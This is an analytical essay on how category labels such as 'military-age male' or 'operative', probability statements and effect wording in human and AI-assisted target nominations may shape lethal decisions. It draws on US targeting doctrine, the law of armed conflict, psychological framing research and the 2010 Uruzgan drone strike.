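# Category labels and threat-or-harm framing in machine target nominations

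## What a machine target nomination says and how its wording could matter

A target nomination is a proposal, with reasons, to consider a person, vehicle or building for attack. Intelligence analysts once wrote all nominations themselves, but armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks options while a human keeps the formal decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide this software's work into describing a situation, predicting what comes next and recommending an action. They contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target with no further human input. A false identification by such a weapon can kill at once, but one by a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it.

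The person deciding whether to strike may never look at the raw video or listen to the intercepted call. They mostly receive a description, which includes a category label (a word or code for the kind of person or object targeted, such as "operative" or "naval facility"), some indication of how sure the system or analyst is, and an account of what a strike would achieve or whom it might hurt. Several descriptions can fit the same evidence. The question is whether the choice among them changes the decision to kill.

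Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, think people have been too quick to treat the software as a harmless aid. In the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, including Lavender, they see software taking part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and they argue that this can displace human judgment from legally significant decisions. Their argument concerns the software's overall influence, and the wording of a nomination is one way the software could influence those decisions.

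### From the sensor to the commander

The United States has released enough of its targeting procedure for an outsider to follow a nomination step by step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2018) joint targeting doctrine describes a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, execution, and assessment of the result. The phases overlap, and an unexpected target may go through them with less information on file than a planned one.

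Software can be involved from the very start, when a computer-vision model searches drone or satellite imagery and marks what it finds. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, each find appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). Analysts remain responsible for checking the label. At this stage the labels are only class names. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and surface vessels among the classes that one Army corps looks for. According to the same article, the whole staff receives the labelled detections in real time, so an officer who plans artillery fire can see a label as early as the imagery analyst who is supposed to check it.

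If the find looks worth pursuing, it becomes a "target development nomination" and staff open an electronic folder for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) prescribes the fields. Basic development of an individual requires an identifier, a location (the last known country is enough), a code for the person's function and a statement of why the person matters to the adversary. Intermediate development adds a description that distinguishes the person from others, a fuller account of what the person does, the expected consequences of acting against them, and the sources. A photograph is "highly desired, but not required".

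The next readers may be the intelligence agencies, which vet the folder and vote on it. In the standards' sample folder, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, the imagery agency abstains, and the National Security Agency concurs with a comment. By 2018 the doctrine had made vetting optional. Commanders are to request it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterized or that may also serve civilians. The agencies' responses do not limit a commander's authority to strike.

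A label can matter well before anyone decides on a strike. The 2016 standards waive intermediate development and vetting for units, personnel and equipment that by nature and purpose clearly perform a military function. A nomination could therefore skip some of the scrutiny that would have tested its label if that label makes the military function look obvious. This is an inference from the rule, and the standards include no figures on how often it happens.

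Next, a validation board checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and places it on a list of targets with or without restrictions. Component commanders, such as the one in charge of the air forces, pick targets from these lists for a set period. Staff merge the picks into a draft in order of priority, and the joint force commander approves it. Targeteers, the specialists who prepare targets, then condense each folder into a brief for the planners who assign aircraft and weapons, so by this stage a reader may have a summary of other people's summaries.

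Not every strike goes through this process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in the 2016 standards that forces in a crisis may engage entities that nobody has vetted. Rozouvan (2026) draws on conversations with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, and reports that the system can complete the link from sensor to weapon once a human approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval and passed the data on by phone or tablet, and a phone screen has little room for caveats. The standards also bind only the Defense Department, and Aftergood (2016) notes in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* that they do not govern lethal operations by the CIA.

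### Evidence, label, probability and effects

Dividing a nomination into four parts is useful because a writer can change some of them without changing the others. The sample folder in the 2016 standards, about the figurehead of a terrorist group, "John Doe" (both fictional), contains most of what is needed to illustrate them.

The evidence is what sensors and informants recorded. For Doe, it includes a photograph, his height, a scar on his leg, a television appearance and the serial numbers of the underlying reports.

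The category label is a conclusion from that evidence. Doe's folder has the function code "A1111, Terrorist, General". Nothing in the code shows whether fifty reports support it or one. The scheme behind such codes is also wider than fighting: a target, as Aftergood quotes the standards, is something that performs a function for the adversary, and one of the official examples of an individual target is the chief accountant of a terrorist group. (The definition covers "engagement or other action", so a place in the system need not mean a plan to kill.)

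The probability statement expresses how likely the label is to be right. The US database has a confidence field for each entry, and if the analyst does not choose a level, the software fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A classifier would supply a number instead. Doe's folder includes no doubt about who he is or what he does, but that may mean little because the folder is meant to illustrate a format.

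The standards treat the two halves of the description of expected effects differently. For military gain, the targeteer must write a statement that answers five questions: how the loss would affect the adversary's capability, how badly, for how long, with what advantage or disadvantage to US forces, and how the adversary would react. Danger to civilians goes into a separate field for "collateral damage considerations". The standards give the example "Individual travels and resides with wife and three children." If no agency submits anything, a stock sentence says so, as in Doe's folder. Agencies answer the question about civilians alongside their vetting vote, but the answer is not part of the vote. When the target is an individual, the standards do not require a formal estimate of collateral damage, although forces in the field often make one.

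So the form leads its author to compose an argument about the threat but accepts a stock phrase about the harm. Still, it does not make approval automatic. A folder with an empty collateral field counts as incomplete and should not go to vetting. An author can also admit the limits of the gain; the expectation statement for Doe, for example, predicts severe, long-term disruption to his group's morale and guidance but only a "light, short-term disruption" to its operations and attacks. In the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also insist that neither a numerical procedure nor casualty estimates alone may settle the decision, and strikes with expected civilian harm above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

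### One record in two wordings

In an invented record, observers see an adult man at a building four times, and he has one phone contact with a known fighter. A model gives him a score of 0.70 for the class "operative". Planners expect two bystanders within reach of the weapon's effects.

One analyst could sum this up as "military-age male, likely operative; strike removes threat", and another as "unidentified adult man; 3 in 10 chance he is a civilian; two bystanders at risk". "Military-age male" here means a man or older boy who looks to be of fighting age; the phrase has no legal status of its own.

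| Part of the record | Threat wording | Harm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Left out | Left out |
| Category label | "military-age male", "operative" | "unidentified adult man" |
| Probability statement | "likely" | "3 in 10 chance he is a civilian" |
| Expected effects | "strike removes threat" | "two bystanders at risk" |

Both summaries can be true together only under two assumptions. The first is that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70 in every 100 men to whom the model gives 0.70 are operatives. Many classifiers produce uncalibrated scores, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether a score is calibrated. The second assumption is that no operative is a civilian and every man who is not an operative is one. Under both assumptions, the chance that this man is a civilian is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Later uses of the record rely on both assumptions, though the second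 is less secure in law than it looks.

Suppose the strike would kill all three people and both bystanders are civilians. The expected deaths are then 0.7 operatives and 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 civilians. Neither wording gives these totals, and a reader of the threat wording could not work them out because that wording leaves out the bystanders.

In an experiment, officers might approve the strike more often after reading the threat wording because of its tone, or because it omits the two people nearby. A clean test of wording must keep the content fixed and change one part at a time. For example, it could compare "70% likely to be an operative" with "30% likely to be a civilian" and mention the bystanders in both versions. Comparing the two full summaries would be closer to what a commander might see, but it would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the missing facts.

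### The law that the label touches

"Operative" is not a category in the law of armed conflict, which divides people into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a state's armed forces other than medics and chaplains. An enemy may attack them at almost any time unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Everybody else is a civilian. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

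What counts as direct participation is contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three conditions in its 2009 guidance: the act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people and objects; it must cause that harm directly; and it must support one side against the other. Firing a rocket meets these conditions, but cooking for the people who fire it does not. In wars against armed groups, the ICRC accepts that members with a continuous combat function lose civilian protection. The United States takes a broader view, under which being a member of the group can be enough to lose that protection.

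An "operative" might be a bomb-maker or the group's accountant. In the Red Cross's view, the accountant is still a civilian. If the model's class includes people like him, the assumption that no operative is a civilian is false, and the 3 in 10 figure in the harm wording is too low.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. The treaty gives no number for how much doubt is enough. In practice, decision-makers can apply the rule only if they notice the doubt, and they may notice it more readily in "3 in 10 chance he is a civilian" than in "likely operative", where only the adverb signals it.

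The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and for some years the Defense Department denied that the doubt rule bound it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on the West Point law blog Articles of War, recounts that the 2015 edition of the department's Law of War Manual quoted both articles and then asserted that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The December 2016 edition took the same position, according to the series. The Manual's drafters worried that a presumption would put civilians at greater risk, in part because fighters could exploit it by hiding among civilians.

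On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense reversed its position. Under the new text, quoted in another post in the Articles of War series, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption is a "starting point" for good-faith judgment. In its announcement, the Department also pointed to a new section on precautions for verifying targets and affirmed that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on a good-faith assessment.

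How much this changes is unclear. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, calls the revisions significant as a reading of the law but thinks they create confusion about how to carry them out. A lawyer with experience of advising on strikes wrote in the Articles of War series that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations", and that the Manual does not tell a legal adviser what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Every military practitioner with whom the lawyer had discussed the change disliked it, though this is an informal sample of unstated size. The same problem arises with the invented record, because neither the treaty nor the new text gives a threshold to compare with 0.70. US forces do use a working standard, positive identification, which requires reasonable certainty that a target is lawful before they attack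 it, but this standard does not give a numerical threshold either.

The other rule at stake is proportionality, which forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. To apply it, the attacker must know whether the man has been labelled correctly. If he is a fighter, his death is part of the advantage and the harm is to the two bystanders. If he is a civilian taking no part in hostilities, an attack aimed at him is unlawful whatever the advantage, so mislabelling him is a different kind of mistake from miscounting the bystanders.

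### Where framing comes in

A framing effect occurs when people judge or choose differently because of how the same facts are described. Risky-choice framing presents the same sure and uncertain options as either gains or losses, and psychologists devised prospect theory for this situation. Attribute framing describes one feature of an option positively or negatively, such as a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure. Goal framing stresses either the benefit of doing something or the disadvantage of not doing it, as in "a strike removes the threat" or "without a strike the threat remains".

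The invented record does not fit neatly under any of these. Its probability statement is close to attribute framing, but "operative" and "civilian" also have associations of their own. "Strike removes threat" and "two bystanders at risk" describe different consequences of the same strike, so evidence from the classic experiments, in which the outcomes are equivalent, applies to this contrast only by analogy.

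There is little direct evidence about targeting software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that decision-support systems may undermine careful judgment because of framing effects. The warning may well be right, but the paper they cite for it, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), did not test soldiers or software.

People disagree about how much danger comes from the wording of nominations. Some argue that labels make killing easier, because a word like "militant" lets a reader approve a death without thinking of the person who would die. Defenders of military practice answer that training, vetting, legal review and positive identification lead professionals to examine the evidence rather than rely on the label. Others blame the definition of the category, because a model built on a loose definition of "operative" will nominate the wrong people however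 carefully the nomination is worded.

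## The case that labels make killing easier

Most people find it hard to kill somebody they think of as a person, and critics of targeting language argue that a label can remove that difficulty even when nobody lies. An analyst can believe the label, a commander can rely on it in good faith, and a lawyer can find that the file satisfies the rules, all without picturing the man who may die as a result. If the critics are right, the concern is mainly about conscientious officers, because someone who doesn't mind killing doesn't need a label to make it easier.

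The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett extend the argument to software in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They think that phrases such as "collateral damage" and "surgical strikes" sanitise violence, and that software distances decision-makers from it further. When an algorithm flags somebody's "pattern of life" as suspicious, staff may take the flag for neutral statistics and question it less than they would a colleague's opinion. Dorsey and Moffett also report a claim by US Central Command that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour during the recent fighting in Iran. At that pace, staff would have little time to check the basis for each label. The article also cites about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran, but nobody can tell from that total how much the wording, or even the software, contributed.

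### Moral disengagement

The psychological theory behind the critics' case comes from Albert Bandura of Stanford University. In his account, people learn standards of conduct and hold themselves to them. Expecting to feel guilty holds people back from hurting others, but only if they recognise that their standards forbid what they are about to do. Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid this recognition, so that they can do harm without giving up their standards. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he described eight mechanisms, which act on the deed, the person's own part in it, its consequences or the victim.

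Euphemistic labelling changes how people describe killing. The phrase "strike removes threat" describes an outcome that few would object to and omits the death that produces it.

Displacement of responsibility need not change how a person describes the act. An officer may know that a man will die but regard the decision as someone else's. In Bandura's examples, that someone else is a superior. Critics of decision-support systems argue that officers can also shift responsibility to software. This extends the theory, because a program cannot give orders or take the blame.

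Dehumanisation means not seeing the victim as fully human. An officer may do this even while using plain words and accepting responsibility for the death. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, distinguishes two forms. In the animalistic form, people speak of others as beasts and feel contempt or disgust. In the mechanistic form, they treat others as objects or data and feel indifference. Representing a person as a dot on a map with a score of 0.70 would be an example of the mechanistic form.

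A remedy for one mechanism may not address another. An army could replace "neutralise" with "kill" in every document and still have officers who believe the system has already made the decision.

It is less clear that "operative" dehumanises anyone. An operative makes plans and carries them out, so the word implies that the man has a mind and is guilty. Bandura treated blaming the victim as a separate mechanism from dehumanisation, and some experimental evidence suggests he was right.

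### Experiments on softer words and harsher descriptions

The closest test of euphemism is *Controlling the Narrative* (2021), in which Alexander Walker and colleagues asked 1,906 US residents to evaluate actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". Participants judged the same action more favourably when they read the agreeable term. Adding a detailed description of what the action involved reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A commander who sees only the summary of a nomination is in the position of the participants who read only the term. However, the participants were members of the public judging what other people had done, and none of them had to authorise anything.

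An older experiment, from 1975, did measure behaviour. Ed Diener and colleagues gave adults the chance to be physically aggressive towards another person and described the activity either as a game or as aggression. People behaved more aggressively when it was called a game, and Bandura cited the result as evidence for euphemistic labelling. However, the participants knew they were in a psychology study and may have taken "game" to mean that nobody would get hurt, whereas an officer who reads "neutralise" knows that the man will be killed.

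In the same year, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested responsibility and dehumanisation together. Male students believed they were giving electric shocks to groups of people as punishment for bad decisions. They first overheard the group described as perceptive and understanding, as animalistic and rotten, or in neutral terms. They then set the shock either on their own responsibility or as part of a shared decision. They gave stronger shocks when they had heard the group insulted and when they shared the responsibility, and the description made the bigger difference. Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of a targeting label, because a few overheard words changed how much pain people were prepared to inflict. However, the words that led to stronger shocks were insults that no targeting form contains.

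Stanley Milgram's obedience studies show how much a person's role can matter even when the words stay the same. When participants pressed the switch themselves to give fake shocks, 26 of 40 went on to the highest level, compared with 37 of 40 when they did a supporting task and somebody else pressed it. An analyst who writes a nomination has something like the supporting role.

*Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) complicates the critics' case. It reports that dehumanising language made people more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm one for behaving immorally. In its surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more supportive of drone strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but not of strikes that killed terrorists. If this carries over to the military,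 dehumanisation is a greater danger to the two bystanders in the invented record than to the man himself, because the label "operative" already makes his death look deserved.

None of the participants in these studies were soldiers deciding whether to kill. Experiments that give police officers a dispatcher's description before they decide whether to shoot are closer to that situation. Lushenko wrote in November 2025 that researchers had not tested the claim that drones and artificial intelligence dehumanise targets. By then, he and his co-authors had run a survey experiment on the claim with Americans and planned to repeat it with Israelis.

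### The vocabulary of targeting

Targeting has its own words, some from manuals and some from slang, and they leave out different things.

"Squirter" is slang for a person who runs for cover during an air attack. An investigation by Nick Turse in The Nation (2013) documents its use by a Predator drone pilot and his sensor operator, who controls the camera. A helicopter crew used the verb form while firing. The word leaves out the reason for running. Civilians also run from missiles, so an observer can learn very little about who someone is from seeing them run.

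The *Washington Post* reported in 2003 that US planners had a program called "Bugsplat" for predicting blast patterns, and *Rolling Stone* reported in 2012 that "bug splat" was military slang for a man killed by a drone. The slang likens a dead man to an insect on a windscreen, a clear case of animalistic dehumanisation. But planners used the program to reduce civilian casualties, so an ugly name is poor evidence that the procedure behind it is careless.

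In the leaked US documents that *The Intercept* published in 2015 as the Drone Papers, "jackpot" means that an operation got its target. The term leaves out everyone else the operation killed, including men recorded as enemies by default.

"Neutralise" comes from the treaty definition of a military objective. That definition, quoted in the Lieber Institute article, lists "destruction, capture or neutralization" as separate outcomes. The word is useful for a bridge or a radar, which can be put out of action without being destroyed. When it is applied to a person, it can mean arresting, wounding or killing them.

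"Collateral damage" is also an official term, with its own field on the US target form. It covers dead relatives as well as broken windows, and the word "collateral" describes both as incidental to the attack.

"Military-age male", or "MAM", sounds more neutral than any of these. According to The Nation, an Army handbook on preventing civilian casualties cited it as an example of "leading language" because it implies that the people it describes belong to an armed force. Yet a 2008 Marine Corps manual used the same abbreviation to teach restraint, stating that MAMs who run from Marines have not shown hostile intent by running. The abbreviation therefore does not force a reader to assume that a man is hostile.

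A list of such words also does not establish cause. Crews may use slang because they have already stopped thinking about the people on the screen, or because it is short and everyone on the radio knows it.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Documents from one strike show the words people used almost minute by minute. People watching video wrote and spoke every description, and no software nominated the target. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) publishes the official transcript, which the *Los Angeles Times* had obtained through a freedom of information request. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US command in Afghanistan adds about 2,000 pages.

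A twelve-man Special Forces team, with Afghan police and soldiers, had flown to the village of Khod before dawn to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio talk suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A gunship spotted vehicles some kilometres to the north, and a Predator drone piloted from Nevada arrived at about 05:10 to watch them. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched while another typed conclusions into a chat with the intelligence coordinator in the Predator's crew. The Predator's pilot radioed what he thought relevant to a controller standing beside the ground force commander. The commander, who could not see the vehicles, would decide whether to attack.

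At first the crew talked about "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from McHale's file. He dates the switch to "MAM" to 05:34, when the sensor operator read out a chat message from the screeners about a "MAM" in the back of a pickup truck. The crew used the term routinely from then on. Within two minutes of that message, the screeners were also the first to report a child.

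Gregory's account allows a comparison between what the screeners typed and what the pilot told the ground team.

| Time | Screeners' chat | Pilot's radio report |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | "possible weapon on the MAM" | a MAM with a "possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | "at least one child", then "two children" | "two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | a man "assisted child" into the vehicle | "potential use of human shields" |
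| From 07:10 | vehicles "evading", then "too far away" to be flanking | Nothing about this assessment |

The pilot added the word "possible" when he mentioned the children. He had just complained to his crew that the screeners were quick to identify children but slow to identify a rifle, and he later told McHale that he used the word for any call his crew was unsure of. The comparison has weaknesses. An intelligence sergeant who later read the chat messages into the record maintained that every call before the strike had been only "possible", although none of the messages he read included the word. The report of human shields may refer to a separate scuffle that the crew thought they saw in another vehicle.

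Two hours later, the crew and screeners began calling the children adolescents. At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 military-aged males (MAMs), no females and two possible children, and the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve without asking the screeners, and the pilot passed on "early teens". The screeners agreed with "adolescents", then reduced the count of adolescents to one. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

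He later told investigators that he took "adolescent" to mean a fifteen-year-old, "a young adult", and that a military-age male could be as young as thirteen. The pilot and the controller could therefore agree on a word while picturing boys of different ages.

Shortly after 08:40 the commander cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack. According to The Nation, the Predator's pilot briefed them that there were about 21 MAMs (military-aged males) and three rifles. The quoted sentence mentions no child or adolescent. The helicopters fired Hellfire missiles and rockets. The Predator did not fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The Kiowa crews stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, travelling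 together for safety. Troops who searched the wreckage found no weapons.

The number of dead is still uncertain. US investigators identified 15 or 16, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's public statement, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, and The Nation reports as many as 27 dead.

McHale partly blamed the label. He wrote that everyone involved had assumed that all adult males, and even teenagers old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. He recommended that the military abandon the term "military-aged male" (MAM), despite objections from senior Special Forces officers who read his draft. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, banned it. The Nation found the term in official documents written after the ban.

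General Robert Otto, who led a separate Air Force investigation, agreed with McHale that poor communication by the Predator's crew had caused adolescents to be labeled military-age males. But he did not find the "Top Gun" mentality that an officer had described among such crews, a description McHale accepted.

In the transcript, two crew members shift responsibility to others in ways that closely fit Bandura's theory. The pilot wondered how the possible presence of children would affect the rules for attacking, then said he was not too worried from the crew's standpoint because the judgment belonged to the ground commander. The sensor operator thought that if the men fired first, any civilian deaths would be the enemy's fault. It is unclear whether these thoughts made either man readier to attack, because both already wanted to.

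### Categories as a way of meeting the rules

In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) reads the same transcript as McHale but thinks that hardly anyone on the radio was trying to find out who was in the vehicles. In Holder's view, they had decided that the vehicles were hostile and were working to make a strike permissible. McHale, by contrast, was looking for errors in a system meant to identify the occupants.

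The rules of engagement allowed an attack in self-defence if the vehicles showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. To make that case, the crew and the controller looked for weapons, for passengers who were military-age males and not women or children, and for movement they could describe as tactical. In Holder's account, the strike had to meet these requirements, and people used the category labels to meet one of them. The term "military-aged male" does not appear in the rules, but it served as an informal stand-in for "combatant".

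The exchange at 07:38 is his best evidence. Within about two minutes, "possible children" became "adolescents" whom the controller treated as potential fighters, though nothing on the ground had changed. Two facts that could have counted against the strike were also reinterpreted. When the crew could not see weapons, they supposed the men had hidden them under their clothes. The vehicles' turn away from the soldiers was taken as possible "flanking", or circling round to attack from the side.

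Holder argues that the crew's task rewarded them for seeing whatever would keep the strike lawful and gave them little reason to consider any other explanation. He does not accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians. He acknowledges that this is a single case with no comparable data, so he cannot show that other crews work in the same way. He suspects that they do because researchers have found similar behaviour in courts, police patrols and bureaucratic offices, and because the investigators treated most of the crew's conduct as normal. The second reason seems weaker, since investigators may overlook a habit peculiar to one unit.

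Gregory's reconstruction makes it harder to apply Holder's reading to everyone who was watching. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at Kandahar, arrived in the operations centre shortly after 08:00, read the chat printouts and watched the video. He saw neither a hostile act nor hostile intent, and the likely presence of children made him hesitate. Cowan cared about compliance too, and it led him to recommend a show of force or some other step short of an attack. Officers at Kandahar agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. While they were arranging this, the commander at Khod, who did not know of their plan, ordered the strike.

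### Which came first, the label or the wish to strike?

The label "military-age male" (MAM) did not come first at Uruzgan, as it should have if it had caused the decision. At 04:55, before the Predator had arrived and 39 minutes before the first recorded "MAM", the controller called the vehicles "bad" and told the gunship's crew that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". He based his view on the intercepted radio talk, which was in Pashto. It turned out to have nothing to do with the convoy, whose passengers spoke Dari.

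The term "MAMs" also did not affect everyone the same way. The screeners introduced it, but they kept reporting children and disputed the claim that the vehicles were flanking. They were astonished when the first vehicle blew up. Cowan read their messages, including the term, and advised against a strike.

For the Predator's crew and the controller, then, the intention to strike probably influenced the choice of words more than the reverse. The helicopter crews, however, had no access to the drone's video and knew the passengers only from descriptions. A label could have made killing easier for them, as the critics fear, by giving them a conclusion they had no means of checking.

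Even so, nobody can separate the effect of "MAM" from everything else these crews heard. An early message from the helicopter team referred to 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons, although the Predator's crew never identified any. The helicopter crews also thought they were flying to help "troops in contact", the standard term for soldiers under fire. The commander had asked for a precautionary version of that call, but the qualification was lost as the request was relayed. "Troops in contact" described the situation rather than the passengers, and it may have mattered more than "MAM" because it meant that Americans were in danger.

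A rival explanation gives less weight to the category of person. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) identifies judgments about hostile intent as a major cause of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan and Iraq. Under American rules, an "imminent" threat need not be immediate, so the controller could keep treating vehicles as a threat while they drove away from him. An officer at Kandahar measured the distance between them at 12.8 kilometres. The commander would still have believed that the vehicles were circling round to surround his team if everyone on the radio had said "men" instead of "MAMs".

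McHale thought the strike might not have happened if the Predator's crew had passed on the screeners' assessments. The commander never learned that trained analysts thought the vehicles were leaving, and the choice between "adolescent" and "child" could not have made up for that missing information.

At Uruzgan, people suspected the vehicles first and described the passengers afterwards. With a machine nomination, the order would usually be reversed. A classifier can label a man an "operative" before any officer has noticed him, so the label is the first thing anyone learns about him and cannot result from a wish to kill him in particular. This gives the critics a stronger case against software than they have at Uruzgan, provided that officers respond to the label at all. However, an officer under pressure to find targets may open the file already hoping to approve it.

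## The case that training and procedure keep labels in check

In official accounts of targeting, review begins with the label at the top of a nomination, such as "operative". Military lawyers and officials treat the label as a short statement of what the evidence already supports, and analysts, planners, lawyers and a commander then have several chances to reject it. If they use those chances, it should matter little whether the summary opens with "operative" or "unidentified adult man", because reviewers trained to look past the label will judge the evidence itself.

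Defenders also see a danger in doing without labels. People who describe the same person in their own words can picture him differently, as the crews at Uruzgan did with "adolescent". And nobody can apply the law of armed conflict without sorting people into fighters and civilians. It is honest to call someone an "unidentified adult man" when his status is in doubt, but somebody still has to resolve that doubt before a strike.

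The legal argument is sound, though it supports legal categories such as "member of an organised armed group" better than it supports "operative" or "military-age male". The argument about vocabulary depends on people using the same terms. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, credits the Joint Staff with spreading standard terms for levels of confidence through its doctrine manuals, but objects that the manuals are only advice. In February 2026 it also urged the department, in the title of an advisory, to standardise its targeting terminology. The advisory's text is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem is with category labels or with other terms.

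### The invented record meets its reviewers

In the invented record, the man's "operative" label is based on four visits to a building, one phone contact with a fighter and a model's score of 0.70. Each of the usual checks could turn up something that changes the label or stops the strike.

Analysts seeking positive identification might watch the building for another week and find that it is a pharmacy, or learn that the phone belongs to a shopkeeper who lends it to customers. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the confidence levels that commanders need for positive identification. A score of 0.70 might therefore be enough in one command and too low in another. The Joint Staff replied that the Pentagon's plan had only required it to standardise the terms.

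Vetting brings in other intelligence agencies, which have their own files. One may have a recording of the phone call and know that the two men were arguing about rent. The validation board may accept that the nominated man belongs to the group but still take him off the list because he only keeps its accounts, though he might not be protected under the broader American view of membership.

Collateral damage estimation covers the people other than the target whom a weapon would hurt. Planners who accept the target's label will count the bystanders and leave out the chance that the target is a civilian. But watching a building to count bystanders can also reveal that a label is wrong. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes American specialists who follow people in and out of a building to tell a military headquarters from a school,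 and who ask whether a smaller bomb would do.

A lawyer then considers whether the facts fit a legal category and whether the remaining doubt requires the commander to presume the man is a civilian. Four visits and a phone call do not show what he does for the group, so the lawyer could send the file back without needing new evidence. The commander has the widest choice, because the law permits attacks on fighters but does not require them. The commander can wait, ask troops nearby to detain the man, or call off the strike when a camera shows a family moving in.

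Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, vetting and a formal collateral damage estimate for an individual are both optional, and an urgent target may get even less scrutiny. The legal duty to verify a target still applies in urgent cases, but it requires only what is feasible, and less is feasible when time is short. The outside agencies, which are among the reviewers most likely to have information the model lacked, are also among the easiest to leave out.

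### When a second look adds something

A check protects the man only if the reviewer sees evidence that does not depend on the label. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much such evidence can matter. At a calibrated score of 0.70, the odds that he is an operative are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3 to 1. Suppose a reviewer learns that he earns a monthly wage as a school caretaker, and that among the people the model flags, this is three times as common for civilians as for operatives. The odds fall to about 0.78 to 1, a probability of 0.44, so he is now more likely to be a civilian than an operative.

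If the reviewer only confirms that he is an adult man, which the record already showed, the odds stay at 2.3 to 1. They also stay there if five officers read and sign the same summary, because the signatures make the file look stronger without adding any information about the man.

Reviewers can sometimes check a label without a new source. At Uruzgan, the military lawyer who advised against a strike had read the analysts' messages and watched the video himself. But this works only if someone has time to open the underlying material and does so.

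### What the Israeli military requires of its analysts

The Israel Defense Forces published an official account of two systems after press reports about them, and updated it in October 2026. Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to look into, and Lavender links information about people. The IDF (2024) denies that either system selects targets autonomously. A binding procedure defines whom its forces may attack as members of an organised armed group or direct participants in hostilities. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Expected harm to civilians must be assessed separately for each strike, not once for a whole category of target.

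The IDF also insists that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces may attack, and that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting them. Space War questions how much this distinction matters, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would in effect make a database of supposed Hamas members a list of potential targets.

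On paper, the procedure gives reviewers some independent evidence. An analyst who receives a suggestion from Habsora must examine its basis, using the sources behind it and other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Going back to the sources can catch a mistake that the software made in combining them, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in the sources themselves. The quoted wording also allows the analyst to decide that no additional sources are relevant. Habsora and Lavender both work from material that analysts have already assessed and categorised, so an earlier analyst's mistaken label could reappear in a machine's suggestion and look like confirmation. The account is less specific about how analysts should test what they find in Lavender.

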